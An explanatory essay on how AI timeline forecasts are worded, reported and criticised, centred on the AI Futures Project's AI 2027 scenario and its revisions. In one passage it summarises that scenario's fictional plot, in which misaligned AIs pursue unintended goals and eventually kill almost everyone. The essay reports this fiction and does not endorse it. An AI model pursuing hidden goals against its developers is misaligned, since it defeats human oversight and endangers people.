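# How AI timeline claims and capability forecasts are communicated and criticised

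## What a timeline claim states

An AI timeline claim is a statement about when artificial intelligence will reach a named level of ability. Computer scientists have made such claims for most of the field's history, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky in the 1960s. In 2026, heads of AI companies give dates in magazine interviews, research groups publish revised dates several times a year, and newspapers report the revisions. A capability forecast is a related prediction about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as what score they will reach on a benchmark.

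A complete timeline claim has six parts: an event, a definition of that event, a date, a probability, any conditions, and the source of the estimate (one person, a group, or a model). Claims often reach the public with several of these missing, and two people who seem to disagree by a decade may be giving dates for different events.

### The event and its definition

The event is usually AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ widely on how much of that work AI must do and whether it must match an average office worker or the best specialist, so a date for AGI means little until the speaker defines the term. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher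 bar because it includes physical work and cost. Superintelligence is a level above AGI. The Russian press report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, describes it as AI that reliably outperforms large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years.

Some forecasters have tried to make these words more precise through what they call operationalisation, which means rewriting a vague prediction so that observers can agree whether it came true. AI Futures Project, the small group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, uses three milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines Superhuman AI Researcher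 (SAR) as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's version of AGI, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. These definitions are much more precise than "human-level", although what a company "would rather" do is hard to observe from outside until it has to choose.

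The date depends a good deal on the choice of milestone. At the start of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave even odds that Automated Coder would arrive by late 2029 and AGI by December 2030. Either date is an honest answer to "when does Kokotajlo think it will happen?" His longer record also mixes milestones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his AGI dates back to 2018, but some of these are based on statements about HLMI, about a "point of no return", or about when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

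The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists more things that people call timelines: the time until AI runs AI research without human involvement, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until an overt AI takeover, and until everyone is dead. Warnings about losing control are especially ambiguous. When Eli Lifland, also of AI Futures Project, publicly worried about humanity no longer being in control, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use that phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others use it to mean something like gradual disempowerment.

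### The date and the probability

Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives these chances for AGI. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46%, spread thinly | – |

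The modal year, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, is about a third of the way through 2031, since the cumulative probability is 48% at the end of 2030. The forecast has no finite mean because it includes a chance that the event never happens, and even a 1% chance of that is enough to rule out a finite average.

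A newspaper could truthfully print any of these headlines:

- "AGI most likely to arrive in 2027, says expert"
- "Even odds of AGI by 2031, says expert"
- "AGI will probably not arrive by 2030, says expert"

The expert thinks it 84% likely that AGI will not arrive in 2027, but someone who reads only the top headline may think the expert predicts it for that year. A newspaper that printed the 2027 headline in spring and the 2031 headline in winter would seem to report a four-year delay, even though nobody had changed their mind. The median (2031) is later than the mode (2027) because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive arbitrarily late. This gives the distribution a long, thin tail of late dates, which makes the median later without changing the mode.

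In early 2026, AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old modal year with a newer figure based on medians. It also conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

A single date and probability do not determine the median either. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave 30% by 2040, which Lifland later converted to "something like 2070 median?", with a question mark because the median depends on how the other 70% is spread. The deadline can also be ambiguous, since "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and that one-year difference is half the length of a two-year forecast. Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI from 50% to 65%, and the Russian phrase it used for the deadline (до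 2028 года) is ambiguous in the same way.

### Conditions, and whose number it is

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They called for such a slowdown in the same post. If it happens and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition was not met. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to score, and dropping the condition changes the probability. For example, if a forecaster gives 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%, which is slightly less likely than not.

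A model's output follows from its assumptions, and the people who built the model may not believe it. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model made progress too slow after coding was automated. He calls the adjusted figures his all-things-considered forecast. Quoting the model's output as "Lifland's prediction" misstates his view of both milestones.

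Different models also give different dates. The November update depended on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to that and related evidence. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028 for SAR, a straight-line extrapolation of the "research taste" of AI systems gave July or September 2027, and the group's full model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Less than three months earlier, the same full model had given a probability of under 4% to progress that fast by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. It seems right to treat such outputs as evidence for a forecast and to rely on the forecaster's own statement for the forecast itself.

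A panel's median forecast is the middle answer, and possibly no member would defend it. The median also depends on who sits on the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events), so "the panel thinks" could refer to any of these groups.

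### Forecasts, scenarios, targets, promises and warnings

A forecast gives the probability of an event, so not every sentence with a future date is a forecast. Lifland and colleagues, for example, estimate a "35-65% chance" of TED-AI before 2028. Observers can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, though a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a middling probability was accurate.

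A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which may or may not be its author's central forecast. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a memo dated June 2028. OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces its preface, which includes the line "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Fortune (2026) reported that in the story the S&P 500 has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the story may have helped cause that week's dip in the market, and the trading firm Citadel Securities answered it with economic data, as one would answer a forecast, despite the disclaimer.

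A target is what the speaker is trying to achieve. In April 2026 the AI Futures forecasters wrote that they were "tentatively planning on making quarterly updates", but the next one came out in mid-August. People often set targets that they have a less than even chance of hitting, so it is a mistake to read a company's target for its next system as its median forecast. A promise commits the speaker to doing something. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) makes a mild one: "We intend to regularly update our AI timelines forecasts". Keeping it depends mainly on the forecasters' own effort, and people wouldn't normally attach a probability to it.

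A warning is meant to prompt action, and it can be justified even when the harm it describes is unlikely. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening is well worth warning about, though it probably won't happen. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote in September 2026, "No other human activity poses this level of danger", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That sentence gives no date or probability.

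Speakers freely mix forecasts with warnings. In one post, Lifland announced that his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and added that he felt "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3–12 months. The median is a forecast, but the 3–12 months is part of a warning, and a reader who treats it as a second forecast attributes to Lifland a claim he did not make.

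### "Could", "expect" and "on track"

Many public claims express likelihood with a verb instead of a probability. The standard account of the problem this causes is *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. It recalls an intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, he said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

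Kent proposed a fixed scale: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for about 75% (give or take 12 points), "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. It never became official. Later work suggests that people outside his board had the same problem. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the others. Dhami (2018) reports research showing that the same phrase means different things to different people, and that even one person's reading of it is fuzzy.

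On Kent's scale, "could" belongs with "possible", which means only that an event is neither certain nor ruled out. A headline such as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* is therefore compatible with a probability of 5% or 90%. Zvi jokes about this in *AI #195*, writing that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, then adding, "We also might not."

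Kent hoped that readers would take the newer phrase "we expect" to mean "probable", or roughly 63% to 87%. AI forecasters don't reliably use it that way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) mentions "why I expect superintelligence by 2030". He could mean that superintelligence by then is probable in Kent's sense, or that 2030 is his median, which would make the probability 50%.

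"On track" is arguably worse, because it describes the present pace and leaves the listener to assume that the pace will hold. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises the AI safety researcher's message as "We are on track to build very powerful AI very soon." Christiano himself said there was "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything in a year. Patel's summary gives a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowing down, of a slightly different event, superintelligence able to overthrow the government. Few people who heard only "on track" would guess that Christiano thought this less likely than not.

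According to Dhami, intelligence analysts worry about using numbers because they give a false sense of precision and because others will use them to score the analyst. The first worry has some merit. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Saying "serious possibility" instead is still guessing, and nobody can tell what probability the speaker meant. Speakers who don't want to be scored have a reason to avoid numbers, but their audience has a reason to ask for them, because numbers make it possible to check how accurate the speakers are.

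### Who gives dates, and what they want from them

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, concludes that the subject has only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". It helps to know what each kind of speaker uses a date for.

Developers see systems before release, but they have investors to satisfy and staff to recruit. Their dates can also serve political ends. According to Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Safety organisations want time to prepare, and they use a near date as a premise in arguing for it. Lifland and colleagues reason that if SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace development. These incentives don't make the dates wrong, but they help a reader judge which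 way an error might lean.

Forecasting groups want answers they can score and compare, so they ask many people the same question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by company leaders, researchers and superforecasters with 18 months of actual progress, which is only possible where somebody wrote down a checkable one. Academic surveys are designed to measure the spread of opinion in a field, and they keep their wording constant so that answers can be compared across years.

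Critics generally want the audience to infer less from the date. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts imply, and he wants forecasters to start from those data. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, readers could not infer when mass unemployment would occur from even a perfectly accurate date for AGI.

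The press wants a question that readers can take a side on. *The five most important debates in AI right now*, by the journalist Derek Thompson and a co-author, gave readers arguments to use with relatives at Thanksgiving 2026, for and against "Is recursive self-improvement coming in 2027?" (AI systems improving themselves without human help). A yes-or-no answer about one year can't convey a distribution like the one in the table above.

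### How far apart the claims of autumn 2026 lie

At the end of November 2026, Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with much longer timelines. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These are forecasts of different events, so the 13 years between them don't directly measure how much the two disagree. Full automation plausibly takes longer than superintelligence, since it may require robots and factories as well as software.

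Patel also gives Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities that an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress driven by AI improving AI) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo says above 50% and Erdil says around 20%. That is a real disagreement, but they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case. Zvi's outlook is somewhere between theirs, though he estimates something different, putting SAR in 2027 at "under 50% to happen, but not so far under 50%". Someone at 20% and someone at 55% can sensibly want many of the same precautions, which is hard to see from the dates "2027" and "2040".

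## How AI 2027 was presented and how it was read

Kokotajlo's group published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. He then moved his forecast dates later, and newspapers reported that he was delaying the destruction of humanity. He subsequently moved the dates earlier again, and at the end of November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027, the year in the scenario's title.

### The story, the appendices and the launch

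AI 2027 is a month-by-month story that starts in mid-2025. Eli Lifland summarised the plot on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated coding by early 2027, and China steals its model. The AIs then do most of the work of improving their successors, and they reach superintelligence by December. They are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. An employee quits and leaks the warning signs to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, robots build an economy that can run without people, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months and builds an AI that does what its makers want, though Lifland says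 the characters need a good deal of luck.

A panel beside the text shows numerical forecasts. Five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence), the goals AIs might have, and security. The group also released the code for its timeline simulations. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the project full time, and Romeo Dean wrote the computing and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project, but he rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

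According to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The group invited sceptics to bet against its forecasts, and Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the "superhuman coder" milestone (AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than people) by the end of 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

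### Why the authors wrote a story

Lifland gave three main reasons for writing a scenario. People often said that AI might take over without working out what that would look like, and the authors wanted to fill that gap. A concrete sequence of events also gives other people something specific to disagree with. Finally, a wide audience will read a story to the end, and a story makes the subject feel more real than an abstract argument does. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) add in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often too vague, so they made theirs as quantitative as they could, although this meant depicting "one of many possible futures". They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and wrote another the same way.

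Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. AI 2027 had to give its fictional AI a specific goal, for instance, and Lifland recalls thinking that the one it used was maybe 10% or 20% likely. He says he and his co-authors tried to get the main points right, such as the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement, and accepted that many of the details would be wrong.

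The form also tends to make the dates too early. Suppose, using the group's illustrative numbers, that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and that any of them would slow AI down. An author who picks the likelier outcome each time leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The group gives this as part of the reason its median dates were later than its modal year. A reader who takes such a story's date as its authors' median will therefore usually think they expect AI sooner than they do.

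The same habit can also make a story too tame. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any given month leaves it out, yet it will probably happen at least once in three years. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should have included more such events, though he expected critics to seize on whichever ones it included.

### The title and the authors' dates

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024, and it had not changed a year later. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, a year later than the one in the title. The AI Futures Project records that he gave as his main reason an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, which became part of the timelines supplement. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and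 the authors made few changes of that kind. His own median was 2031, but he said basically everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely single year or close to it.

The foreword calls the scenario the authors' "best guess" and says their goal is "predictive accuracy". On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

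The table shows the median dates of the two authors who published them regularly. "AGI" here means the group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
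| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | same joint estimate | – | – |

In 2025, Lifland forecast a superhuman coder for 2030. That is a somewhat harder milestone than Automated Coder, which he later forecast for early 2032, so the gap between the two dates understates how far he moved. The AGI dates for April 2026 were calculated by subtracting a year and a half, the amount by which the authors said their medians had shifted.

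These revisions are much smaller than the authors' earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when the scenario came out.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had moved to earlier dates mainly because of faster progress in coding. They had previously thought that METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate) was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also revised his judgement of how capable an Automated Coder would need to be, cutting the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

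The August update, by Lifland and colleagues, changed the dates little but clarified the assumption behind them. The authors had not made clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary materials implied the first, but some of them were in practice assuming the second. From August, they all assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the difference between older and newer dates may therefore come from this change in assumption.

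Zvi thought the group moved in the right direction when it shifted to earlier dates in November. But he complained that many people's revisions that month looked like they were making up for not updating sooner, since AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months.

### "Delays timeline": the coverage of January 2026

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, which forecast full coding automation about three years later than its previous model had. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc.'s was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He’s Changing His Timeline", and the Daily Mirror said it would reveal "exactly how long is left". The group replied with a list of three errors in the coverage.

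The first mistake was to imply that the authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 meant that he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. But the authors invited the mistake by putting a year in the title, which looks like a prediction, and by claiming predictive accuracy in the foreword without giving a probability for that year. In their defence, they discussed their uncertainty in several places on the site, and the note about modes and medians had been up for weeks when the January articles appeared.

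The second error was to compare the old modal year with a different kind of figure. The new date on the group's website came from a single run of its model, with each of the many uncertain inputs set to its median. This isn't strictly a median date, which the forecasters get by running the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and taking the middle result. The two methods can give noticeably different dates. A similar effect shows up in Lifland's own forecasts. He told AXRP that his median for Automated Coder was about 2032 and that his median for the gap between that and AGI was 1.25 years. Adding these gives 2033, but his median for AGI was 2035, because both distributions have long tails of late outcomes. The group seems mostly to blame for this error, as few reporters could have worked out the right comparison from what it had displayed.

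The third error was to attribute one author's numbers to another. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, and the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The papers could have learned whose settings they were from the explanation at the top left of the page. Still, Kokotajlo was the public face of the project and the more natural person to quote, and the group has since made his settings the default.

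These mistakes combine when a reader compares the title year with Lifland's AGI median of January 2035 and sees a delay of about eight years. Nobody on the team had changed his mind by that much. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland said that the most likely year for both of them had moved only to around 2028 or 2029.

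The headlines also got the event wrong, an error missing from the group's list. The new model forecast the automation of coding and what would follow, not extinction. In the scenario, humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in 2030. Many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, though Lifland puts it lower. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by saying that Kokotajlo "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and then, in the same sentence, that AI systems would take longer than he first predicted to code autonomously. The second half is roughly right, since he had said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

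Lifland later conceded more than the group's post had, telling AXRP that the name had contributed to readers' focus on timelines, which was stronger than the authors had expected. He thought this was partly good because many people had come to take short timelines more seriously, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

Changing the title wouldn't solve the whole problem. After the group published its next scenario, AI 2040, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü ran an article, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, with a headline saying "it will begin in 2028". The headline used the earliest year available, although the article reports that a wave of mass unemployment will begin some time between 2028 and 2030, and that Kokotajlo gives superintelligence a chance of about 50% by 2029.

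### titotal's critique of the timeline model

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed technical criticism. It examined one supplement, the timelines forecast, and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it.

The simpler of the supplement's two models extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the level at which the forecasters expected a superhuman coder. They gave a weight of about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

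T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T₀/α. With these inputs, that limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Ten doublings take about 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours. Twenty doublings take about 40 months and bring it to more than a century of working time. At 45 months, the horizon becomes infinite.

That limit does not depend on the starting point, so a curve that starts at a nanosecond reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already made this point to AI Futures Project, saying that even "a sloth with an abacus" would get to AGI within a few years. The group answered that it had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" that was never meant for arbitrary starting points, and that the superexponential trend was still a real possibility. That is a fair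 reply to Johnson, but the date at which the curve reaches infinity depends only on two inputs, and the original model treated one of them, the 10%, as certain.

titotal also found that the data could not settle the shape of the curve. METR had 11 data points at the time. A different curve with the same number of adjustable inputs fitted them about equally well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, where the superexponential one gave infinity. The "exponential" option was not a clean alternative either, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which bent that curve upwards too. Run backwards, this assumption implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

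The authors said they relied more on their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that and a superhuman coder. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. titotal at first called the write-up's account of this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the chosen dates in one of its tables, but still thought most readers would assume the fitted curve produced the result.

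The most damaging finding concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed METR's data with a steep curve running through them into 2027. Alexander called a version of it AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted that a newly released model was consistent with it. The timeline model had not produced the curve. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the authors had drawn it to give a rough sense of the forecast. Its caption gave a speed-up of 15% per doubling, while the model used 10%. Lifland then plotted the simulation runs that reached superhuman coders in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the graph did not represent them well. Supporters who checked new results against the graph were therefore not testing the model.

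Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They apologised for the graph, promised to clarify the write-up, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors. They also dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, which titotal had shown was, if anything, evidence against it. They did not accept titotal's main conclusion. Lifland thought it reasonable to adjust a fitted curve by judgement and to model important factors that nobody had yet measured. He noted that an updated version of the model still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

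The reply first said that the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median. Lifland later struck that out and wrote that it plausibly would. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In August 2026 AI Futures Project wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is and so get vastly different dates. titotal had made much the same criticism a year earlier.

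### Did the research make the story look too rigorous?

titotal's broader charge was that readers would see a story with charts, code and long appendices, and conclude that the dates followed from the research. Whether they did depends on the appendix. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished most of the computing forecast early and put its numbers into the story. It also listed hypotheses about the AIs' goals before choosing one. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work, and apart from the spacing of some milestones they mainly explained reasoning that the authors already had. On the year in the title, then, the charge seems to me correct.

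Some of the promotion made this worse. Lifland acknowledged to critics that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and that people could read too much into this. He also said he hesitated to add a prominent warning that the timeline model depended on intuitive inputs, because he feared that people outside his community would then dismiss the model as useless. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. I think it probably was, since readers can't weigh a forecast without knowing how much of it is judgement. However, the supplement displayed three forecasts at the top, including one from the forecasting firm FutureSearch with a median of 2032, so a careful reader could see that different inputs gave very different dates.

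The authors' main defence is that any AGI forecast relies on intuition and that it's better to write the intuitions down. They thought their model was the least bad one available, and publishing it let other people find its faults. The episode supports this defence quite well, as titotal could only find the problems because the code was public, and Lifland changed his forecast partly as a result. When an executive says that AGI is a few years away without explaining why, nobody can check the reasoning in this way.

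The group's August 2026 update includes a simpler model whose forecast readers can reproduce from its stated inputs. The model assumes that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, grows so that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

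Anyone who doubts an input can change it. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04x, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound on the current speed-up from AI. Starting from that figure moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups averaging 4x in an internal survey, and the group derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. Using those two figures moves the date to late spring 2027. The three-year gap comes from different estimates of how much faster programmers work with AI, which researchers can measure, though not easily.

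One commenter objected that being the least bad forecast is no defence, because a forecast has to be good enough for people to rely on. That seems right to me. Publishing a flawed model helps others correct the reasoning behind it, but it doesn't make the output strong evidence. For most readers in 2025, the best evidence in AI 2027 about timing was that several well-informed people thought 2027 a likely year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) provides a better kind of evidence because it compares the scenario with what happened. It initially put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

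The same caution applies to the August 2026 forecast. AI Futures Project extrapolated time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue separately, and all three gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before he set his own uplift inputs.

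## Predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies usually predict a date in an interview or an essay. Unlike the AI Futures Project, they rarely publish the inputs and code behind their predictions. Anyone who wants to check a prediction must first work out what it covers and how sure the speaker was.

### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan and wrote in a blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the prediction that autumn in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. As far as he knew, no other AI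 company had an official date for AGI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined "powerful AI" in a 2024 essay as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Under his definition, it can also do anything a person working remotely can do through a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans, and can work unsupervised on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarised this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

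People could argue indefinitely about whether an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Greenblatt therefore operationalised the definition as a list of work that powerful AI should be able to automate:

- all or virtually all AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers
- virtually all the scientific research that staff could do remotely at most individual companies or labs, in most relevant fields
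- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

He would call the prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, it was obvious that AI systems could do none of this. That deadline gives Anthropic some leeway, since he would normally read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. A company might keep such a system to itself, but he expected strong public evidence soon after.

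Greenblatt also had to guess what probability Anthropic meant, because it had worded the claim in different ways. The blog post says "we expect" and attributes this to Amodei's essay, which says only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. The document sent to the government says it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is weaker than "we expect" and extends the window to the end of 2027. But it also says without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029. Greenblatt settled on about 50% for early 2027.

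Greenblatt's own estimate was 6%. How much the outcome should count for either side depends on what probability Anthropic meant, because the evidence favours one forecaster over another by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If Anthropic meant 50%, for example, the probability of a miss was 50% by its forecast and 94% by Greenblatt's, so a miss favours Greenblatt by about 1.9 to 1.

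| What Anthropic meant | If powerful AI misses the date | If it arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (a loose reading of "could") | 1.3 to 1 for Greenblatt | 4 to 1 for Anthropic |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 for Greenblatt | 8 to 1 for Anthropic |
| 75% ("we expect" on Sherman Kent's scale) | 3.8 to 1 for Greenblatt | 12.5 to 1 for Anthropic |

If Anthropic's prediction turns out to be wrong, that would be fairly weak evidence against the company's judgement, unless Anthropic meant the stronger wording. Greenblatt accepts this and mainly asks that Anthropic admit the error if it happens and revise its views.

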